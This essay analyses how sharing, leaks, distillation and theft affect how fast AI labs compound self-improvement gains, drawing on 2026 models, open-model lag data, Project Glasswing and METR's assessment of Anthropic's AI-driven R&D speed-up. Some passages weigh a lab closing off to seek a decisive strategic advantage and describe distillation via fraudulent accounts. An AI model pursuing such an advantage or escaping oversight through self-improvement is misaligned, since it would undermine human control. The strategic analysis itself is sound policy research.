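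Hoffman's equations can also show what projects would gain by pooling their software. With a and b at 0.5 and p and q at 1, a project working alone grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. If four such projects share all their software and each still spends half its effort writing software, they grow by a factor of 2.72 a year. To keep up, a project working alone would have to be four times as productive at writing software as each member of the group.

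However, a member that receives everyone else's software has less reason to write its own. If each of the four chooses whatever split raises its own intelligence fastest at the moment, it spends only a fifth of its effort on software, and the group grows 2.23 times a year. This is slower than full cooperation but much faster than working alone. The calculation favors sharing by assuming that the four projects never duplicate each other's work.

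### Gains that compound only between laboratories

Sharing can do more than raise the speed of growth. It can make gains compound that would otherwise have died away, as Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows with an equation for the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

In this equation, a has a different meaning from Hoffman's a. It measures how much a gain in AI research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of this potential gain that survives testing, training and release into a successor, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a is 3, σ is 2 and χ is 0.5, R is 0.75 and gains die away. If better testing raised χ to 0.8, R would be 1.2 and gains would compound. People can still be doing much of the work in either case.

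In the basic version of the model, hiring more researchers or spending more on chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, R. A laboratory could therefore improve very quickly through heavy spending while R was below 1, and its progress could still look ordinary after R had passed 1.

With several laboratories, Burtsev puts the numbers in a matrix. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of its own, and other entries give the gain it gets from each of the other laboratories. Suppose two laboratories have reproduction numbers of 0.7, and each passes 0.4 to the other:

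| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's spectral radius, which here is the factor by which the laboratories' gains grow each round once the growth rate settles. If both laboratories have a gain of 1, each produces 0.7 for itself and receives 0.4 from the other, so each has 1.1 in the next round. Their gains compound because they share, since a laboratory working alone would produce only 0.7 from a gain of 1.

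The next table follows a single discovery worth 1 unit to laboratory A. It counts in separate rounds, which simplifies Burtsev's continuous equations.

| Round | A without sharing | A with sharing | B with sharing | Total with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

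The total grows by 10 percent a round, while the gap between the laboratories shrinks by 70 percent, because only 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3, of it is left each time. By round 4, A is three times as far ahead as it would have been alone, but its own discovery gives it almost no advantage over B. The exchange therefore speeds up the takeoff and makes it less local.

Two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 can pass 1 together only if gains flow both ways. If B copies from A but gives nothing back, B benefits, but the pair's reproduction number stays at 0.7. To pass 1, the product of the two transfers must be more than 0.09, the square of each laboratory's 0.3 shortfall. If A passes 0.4 to B, B must return more than 0.225. A leak to a rival can therefore narrow a lead without setting off a joint takeoff.

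*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 model of a leader and a follower, has a one-way flow of this kind.

The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which gets nothing in return. The learning stops if the follower overtakes the leader, so the follower can catch up by copying but needs its own research to get ahead.

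With more laboratories, smaller transfers are enough. If eleven laboratories are each at 0.7 and each passes 0.05 to every other, the network reaches 1.2. This resembles Hanson's picture of a large community whose members each contribute a little. But the calculation assumes that the eleventh laboratory still finds things the other ten have missed.

A laboratory can share advances with partners that aren't its rivals. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) studies feedback between sectors of the economy, where research in one makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A laboratory might therefore gain a lot by sharing its AI with a chip designer, which would not have to pass anything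 on to competing laboratories.

### Three scenarios

Burtsev simulates three ways of organizing AI development. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, every laboratory has a reproduction number below 1, but the laboratories share a great deal. In the third, global competition, blocs work harder and share unevenly, and the network's reproduction number is about 1.15. The simulations run until a laboratory or bloc reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI here means broad competence across tasks, and ASI means a much higher level of performance.

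| Scenario | Effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | AGI and ASI at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 10.4 and 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 7.8 and 10.1 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 10.8 and 16.1 |

The delay is the time before an improvement makes later research more productive. The last column gives each time multiplied by the effort, a rough adjustment that would be exact if there were no delays.

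Global competition reaches AGI first, but apparently only because its blocs work harder. At equal effort, it does about as well as the closed laboratories, and the open ecosystem does much better than both. Even without adjusting for effort, the open ecosystem beats the closed laboratories despite less effort and a longer delay, so those two differences can't explain its advantage.

Burtsev chose the values in the matrices by hand, both the strength of sharing and each laboratory's own reproduction number, and describes all the strategic parameters as illustrative. The comparison shows that strong sharing can make up for a fifth less effort, but it doesn't show that real laboratories share this strongly. The timeline is also arbitrary. Burtsev set the speed of research so that AGI would take 24 years without any feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and put AGI and ASI at 50 and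 80 percent of the way to an assumed limit.

A shortage of hardware could also remove much of the open ecosystem's advantage. In a separate test, Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that capacity grows by about 28 percent a year. Even if the world has eight times the capacity AGI needs when AGI arrives, building enough for ASI then takes about ten years. The open ecosystem's software would be ready in under three years and the closed laboratories' in about six, so both would have to wait for hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, building enough capacity would take about two years, and the open ecosystem would keep its advantage.

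### Would laboratories that share work as hard?

Burtsev assumed that open laboratories would put in 20 percent less effort than closed ones. On the rough scaling used in the table, the open laboratories would still reach AGI sooner unless their effort fell below about 75 percent of the closed laboratories', and ASI sooner unless it fell below about 61 percent. Whether sharing speeds up the takeoff therefore depends on how much it reduces the incentive to do research.

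*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that AI development could be much slower if laboratories agreed on a pace. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Faster research also makes a catastrophe more likely, in which all three would lose everything. When the laboratories race, they put half of their computing power into research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months.

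If the laboratories published everything immediately, they would slow to the same pace without an agreement. No laboratory could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's discoveries would also advance every other laboratory's AI, so it would have to consider all the danger its research added, instead of only a third. Research's share of computing power would fall from 50 percent to 0.06 percent.

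Such an extreme figure depends on extreme assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario and does not treat as an estimate. Gan also points out that laboratories publish after a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Any of these would give laboratories a reason to speed up again.

Each model omits an effect that the other includes. Burtsev's model includes what laboratories learn from one another but fixes how hard they work. Gan's model lets them choose how hard to work, but three laboratories that share everything advance no faster than one laboratory spending the same share of its computing power on research. If a model included both effects, either sharing or improving alone might turn out better.

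Bostrom is similarly unsure about a general rule that forced developers to be open. They might invest less if they couldn't profit from their ideas, but they would also waste less effort repeating one another's work. They would still have some incentives to invest. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a new method to itself for a while, and many researchers prefer employers that let them publish. A company can also profit from a shared idea that makes something it owns more valuable. A mining company, for example, profits from a new way of extracting ore that only its deposits contain, and an AI laboratory might profit similarly from ideas that make its data centres more valuable.

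### What a self-interested laboratory would do

In Hoffman's model, a self-interested project would always sell its services, because it loses nothing by doing so. It would give its software away only if it got something in return. In Burtsev's model, the choice between sharing advances and improving alone depends on whether a laboratory wants to be as capable as possible or to be ahead of the others.

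If one of the eleven laboratories in the network that reaches 1.2 stops publishing its own work but keeps reading everyone else's, the network's reproduction number falls to 1.15. That laboratory's gains settle at about 11 percent above those of each of the others, but within a few rounds it is less capable than it would have been if it had kept publishing. If all eleven stop publishing, each returns to 0.7 and no laboratory's gains compound.

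Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, assume that developers care only about their position relative to their best rival. Opening a model brings a developer outside help, such as bug fixes, improvements and new recruits, but its rivals can use the model too. A developer therefore opens its model only if doing so helps it more than it helps its best rival.

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are behind have more reason to be open than those in front. Suppose three developers are at 100, 90 and 60. If the leader would gain 5 by opening its model but the second developer would gain 8, the lead would shrink from 10 to 7, so the leader keeps its model closed. If the third developer would gain 5 by opening its model and the leader only 2, the gap between them would narrow from 40 to 37. A leader may still open a model that mostly helps developers far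 behind. If opening it gave the leader 5, the second developer 2 and the third 20, the leader would extend its lead over the second to 13.

An agreement to share advances would be hard to enforce while laboratories can hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines agreements to slow down when rivals can see a firm's internal progress only once it releases a product. A longer delay before release lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so breaking it is more tempting. A laboratory that had promised to publish could exploit the same delay by holding back its best work for six months.

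### When a loner still wins

A lone laboratory pulls ahead of a group only if its reproduction number is higher than the group's. A laboratory at 1.05 falls steadily behind the pair at 1.1, even though its own self-improvement is explosive. At 1.2, its gains grow about 9 percent per round relative to the pair's, so the ratio between them doubles in eight rounds.

A loner may not need such a high reproduction number, R, if its rounds are shorter. Burtsev shows that when research moves very fast, the growth rate of gains approaches the logarithm of R divided by the delay. A group with an R of 1.1 and a delay of half a year then increases its gains by 21 percent a year. A loner with a delay of 0.3 years, as in the closed scenario, matches this with an R of only 1.06. A laboratory that doesn't have to wait for others to publish, and can skip adapting their methods to its own systems, might well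 have this shorter delay.

Even a strong laboratory would improve faster with a partner. If a laboratory at 1.2 exchanges 0.4 each way with a laboratory at 0.7, the pair reaches about 1.42. But the weaker laboratory's gains, which would have died away on its own, then settle at about 55 percent of the stronger one's. The stronger laboratory has to choose between a faster takeoff with a partner and a slower one alone, and a laboratory that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would choose to work alone.

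Probably no laboratory can make this choice yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, raises the productivity of AI research. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if the figure were at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports suggest it is about 9 percent, or 60 percent of that threshold. METR, where two of the economists work, calls the calibration "very loose" (METR, 2026), and the economists think the figure has been rising. The estimate also uses industry-wide data on algorithmic progress, so it probably includes some of what laboratories learn from one another. A laboratory that cut itself off might be further below the threshold than the estimate suggests.

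That estimate leaves out money. Cunningham and colleagues also describe loops in which a better AI earns more, and the earnings buy chips and data that improve the next one. A single firm's revenue can drive these loops without any change in the wider economy. The strengths of the loops add up, so if research feedback supplied 0.6 and the revenue loops another 0.5, the total would be 1.1, above the threshold. A laboratory in this position could compound its gains without sharing its methods, as long as it kept selling its products. If it withdrew them to concentrate on self-improvement, as UberTool did, it would fall back below the threshold.

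A laboratory could also share at first and close later. While its own reproduction number is low, it gains from the exchange. Once the number is high enough, it can stop publishing and keep what it has learned. Bostrom warns that if developers share everything and computers are already powerful enough, the winner may be whoever adds one last insight to the shared knowledge, and a small group has a fair chance of finding it. Under closed development, the same group would have to discover everything itself.

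A laboratory that stops sharing its advances has limited time to use its lead, because its reproduction number falls again as research gets harder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios for a single developer, with *a* = 3, the number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and is above 1 only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit of the current approach. AGI is at 50 percent, so a laboratory that stopped sharing at the start of this phase would need partners again before reaching AGI.

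## Whether a leader can keep its advances, and who benefits first when they spread

A laboratory that publishes nothing can still lose its lead by selling access to its best model. The economist Parker Whitfill made this point against people who expect recursive self-improvement to secure the position of today's leaders, including Amodei, who has argued that it could entrench America's lead over China. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival with access to GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9. The rival then has the best model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

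### What a fast follower saves

A fast follower is a developer that lets others pay for an advance and then builds on the result. Suppose OpenAI and a follower each have $9 billion. OpenAI spends $2 billion on GPT-7 and $3 billion on GPT-8, which leaves $4 billion for GPT-9. The follower pays $1 billion to use GPT-8 and has $8 billion left, so it can spend twice as much as OpenAI on the model that determines who leads. To match that spending, OpenAI would have to earn $4 billion from GPT-7 and GPT-8.

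The follower also loses time, because OpenAI can use GPT-8 to develop GPT-9 before releasing GPT-8. If OpenAI tests GPT-8 for three months before release and each generation takes three months to develop, GPT-9 will be ready when the follower starts using GPT-8. Whitfill argues convincingly that a follower can stay close for little money, but to get ahead it would also need more chips than the leader or a better way to use them.

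### What it costs to keep a model back

Whitfill guessed that people were counting on OpenAI to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and asked how OpenAI could do that, legally or technically. A contract can forbid customers from building a competing model, but a request to speed up training code looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or an AI lab.

OpenAI's simplest defence is to keep GPT-8 inside the company. This frees the chips that would have served customers, but OpenAI gives up the income from its best product, and a competitor with a slightly weaker model could take those customers.

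OpenAI could instead sell GPT-7 while GPT-8 works on GPT-9. The follower can then use GPT-7 to build its own equivalent of GPT-8, so it stays about one generation behind. How much this protects OpenAI depends on how much each generation improves on the last. OpenAI could also sell very capable but narrow models, or finished products of its AI, such as a program. A rival would learn less from these about building general AI, but they would also be useful to fewer customers.

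A leader could also limit how much each customer uses its model, because doing AI research through the model takes a lot of computing. But a limit low enough to slow a rival laboratory would also slow the customers who spend the most. OpenAI already hides most of the reasoning its models write out before answering, so that rivals can't train on it. This also prevents honest customers from checking that reasoning.

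None of these measures helps if the advance gets out in some other way. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that narrow a winner's margin, and information leaks out of the AI industry through several channels.

### Papers and people

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it had done so. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, with its weights and a paper on the training method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its score, which is also the time between the release of o1's first version and that of R1. About four months after o1's release, then, anyone could read how to get a similar result.

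Laboratories withhold some information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included its data recipe. Even outside evaluators' reports can have gaps, as METR's did after Anthropic redacted material.

Researchers who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, the laboratory's chief scientist. Nobody can memorize a model's weights, but a researcher can easily remember which one of fifty experiments worked. A new employer can then use that result and avoid repeating the forty-nine that failed.

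### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Laboratories do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid.

The dispute grew a year later, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). A busy programmer could produce as many exchanges as each account did on average, fewer than 700, so a limit on each account would have had to be very low to stop the laboratories.

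If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, the laboratories collected about 16 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Answers on this scale can't replace pretraining, so a distilling laboratory still has to pay for most of its own training. But the answers can help a great deal after pretraining, when a developer teaches the model to write code or use tools.

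Anthropic's figures count how much the three laboratories took, which is easier to measure than how much their models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying. Moonshot had the best open-weight model by December 2026, but it might have built one nearly as good without Claude.

Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use, so a leader can prevent it by keeping GPT-8 to itself. A follower that does distill a model learns to imitate its answers but doesn't learn how the leader trained it.

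### Theft

In Whitfill's example, GPT-8 is good enough at AI research to build its own successor. A thief who copied its weights would have the model the same day, however long it had taken to build. Keeping the model inside the company doesn't protect against theft and may encourage it, since a rival that can't buy access has more reason to steal. The thief would need enough chips to run GPT-8 and wouldn't get the code and data that produced it, but GPT-8 could help to work those out.

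Insiders can steal a laboratory's advances. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. He took designs and documents, which help a rival more slowly than finished weights would. A laboratory can protect its weights by giving fewer people and machines access to them, but its researchers need the weights for their experiments, so strict security slows the research that keeps it ahead. Strict security also doesn't protect the laboratory from its own government, which could take control.

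### How far behind the open models are

Some developers give away their models' weights. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that it had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models. The comparison is more complicated if the agents are states, because the best closed model was American but a Chinese laboratory had released the best open-weight model.

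How far open models lag depends on the day the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Averages are therefore more informative. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete.

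Mozilla also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted curves are limited evidence for that projection, and Mozilla advocates for open software.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can practise on public questions, or train on them by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1.

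The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, was about equal overall to an OpenAI model from December 2025, and about equal at hacking to an Anthropic model from February 2026.

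All these comparisons use closed models that the public can try. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a laboratory uses each model internally for two months before releasing it, a measured lag of three months is really five.

Open models weaken most of the leader's defences against a fast follower, since nobody can ration a downloaded model or close its users' accounts. A laboratory can start from a free open model that is a few months old and spend its whole budget on the next advance.

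### When rivals find the same thing

Even if a leader stopped every leak, its rivals would still make the same discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. Neither company could have kept the result to itself for long. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input on 16 October, before OpenAI's refutation was available to read.

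The same thing happens with software security flaws. People who find a flaw usually tell the program's maintainers and give them time to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that this custom assumed nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic no longer believes that, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports more rediscoveries as models improve, but gives no figures.

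We can learn little about what rivals can find from the duplicate counts in Anthropic's public list of flaws, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck instead takes the increase in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

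A famous conjecture and the code of a public program are also unusually easy targets, because everyone can see them and check whether an answer is right. A laboratory that has found a better training method has an advantage, because its rivals may not know there is anything to look for until it sells a model that can do something new. DeepSeek, for example, could see from OpenAI's o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, even without knowing OpenAI's method.

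### Sharing can change who is in front

Suppose a laboratory's capability is its computing power multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. Laboratory A has excellent algorithms and few chips, and laboratory B has the reverse.

| | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Capability | Capability once B has A's algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

A leads B by 4 to 3 while A keeps its algorithms secret, but once B has them, B leads by 12 to 4. Although A made the discovery, it is only as capable as before, and B gets all of the gain because it has more chips to run the algorithms on.

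The two laboratories' combined capability rises from 7 to 16, so they have a large gain to divide. If each unit of capability earns $1 billion a year, A's algorithms are worth $9 billion a year to B. A currently earns $4 billion a year and could more than double that by licensing them for $5 billion a year. It would refuse if B could use its added capability to take A's customers, or if A thought its lead would soon be worth far more than money.

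A could also ask for chips in return for its algorithms. If B gives it 1.2 units of computing power, A reaches 8.8 and B reaches 7.2. Both have more than doubled, and A still leads, though by 22 percent instead of 33. Any transfer of more than 1 unit keeps A in front. But if both laboratories care only about their relative position, no trade can satisfy both, because any change that helps one hurts the other.

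A also has to trust B, since B could stop paying and A couldn't take its algorithms back. A would be safer renting B's chips and running its own software on them. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, which both develop competing models, without having to give them its training methods.

A can share more freely with laboratories that have few chips, because they would still be far behind. A has to be careful about sharing even old work with B, because B overtakes A once B's efficiency exceeds 1.33, a third of A's. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, A's methods from a year ago are enough to bring B level with A.

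The lags measured in 2026 are much shorter than a year. If B gets A's algorithms four months late, A's current methods are only 1.44 times as efficient as B's, and B leads by about 8.3 to 4. With that lag, A stays ahead only if algorithmic efficiency grows more than 27-fold a year. A leader with better algorithms but fewer chips therefore needs either much better secrecy than the industry has managed or a very fast takeoff.

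This calculation treats the lag between whole models as a lag in algorithms. If the Chinese laboratories have fewer chips than the American leaders, as most observers believe, their algorithms must be closer to the leaders' than their models' scores suggest, or they must be getting a lot of help from distillation. A secret algorithm would then protect A for an even shorter time.

### Project Glasswing

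A laboratory can also let others use a model without giving them the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build complete attacks that exploit them by itself. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to about fifty partners that build and maintain important software, so that they could repair their programs before attackers had anything similar.

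Their head start was short. On 14 August the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai, too, gave selected security partners access first. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic had kept the weights of Mythos Preview, but other developers had similar capabilities about four months after it was announced.

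An open model as strong as Mythos Preview may have taken longer to appear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Some partners used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which owns the Firefox code and employs people to fix it, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

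Much of the internet also depends on open-source programs, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than a thousand of these. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, fixed more than 2,100 flaws of all kinds in their own code in three weeks. These businesses had no early access to Mythos Preview, yet they benefited sooner than the open-source projects Anthropic had scanned.

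Anthropic publishes a running count for the open-source programs. The May figures for reports and fixes come from a copy of that count on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a computer security project. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
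| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number waiting for one tripled. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that rate of fixing, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

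Critics cite less favourable figures. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes by November, 15 more than in September.

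Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference between 217 and 629 to how the flaws were counted. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of progress on open-source software. Neither includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products, so both understate what the partners gained.

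Some reports may not need a fix. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, though someone still had to read them all. Finding flaws had become easy, but checking and fixing them still took people's time, so the projects with the fewest people gained least from the scan. People's time limited the gains here as chips did in the example of A and B, where B had most of the chips and gained most from A's algorithms.

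A released fix protects only the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that AI can turn a security fix into a working attack before users receive the update. An attacker may therefore benefit from the fix before the program's users do. So far, attackers seem to have used few of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck tracked 442 that were publicly catalogued and knew of two that attackers had used.

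Anthropic has since widened access to its models for security work. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers. It also decided that it could no longer count on flaws staying secret. For serious flaws reported from January 2027, it will normally wait 30 days before publishing instead of 90, which leaves maintainers less time to repair them before attackers can read about them. Anthropic offers maintainers a ready-made fix where it can, but in May some had already asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

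## What the AI laboratories of 2026 show about AI speeding up its own development

In Project Glasswing, AI models found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. A similar backlog could hold up AI research if models produce code and ideas faster than a laboratory can test them. Outsiders had little direct evidence on this until 2026, when the laboratories began to publish more about how they use their own models. That autumn, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

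### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the team worked. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

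The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

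Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured, which was performance on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests, which makes further gains harder to measure.

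METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when progress first sped up. It also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

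Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that conclusion is especially hard to judge without the missing details.

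Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its rivals. This is plausible, because a rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, and how, could skip many failed experiments. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

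Whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher true figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

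METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Anthropic's own figures

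Anthropic has published several measures of its own. The table takes them from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which covers the period to mid-2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day | 1 (taking 2024 as the base) | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| How much faster Claude made a small training program run | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
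| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than the researcher had | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Speeding up the training program is a better test of research skill, because Claude has to rewrite the code, time it and try again, and the result must still pass the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But people have already decided what Claude should improve and how to measure it.

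The last row comes closest to measuring research judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whose next step was better. Choosing moments when the researcher had done badly favours the model, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgment than researchers. But newer models do better than older ones on the same moments.

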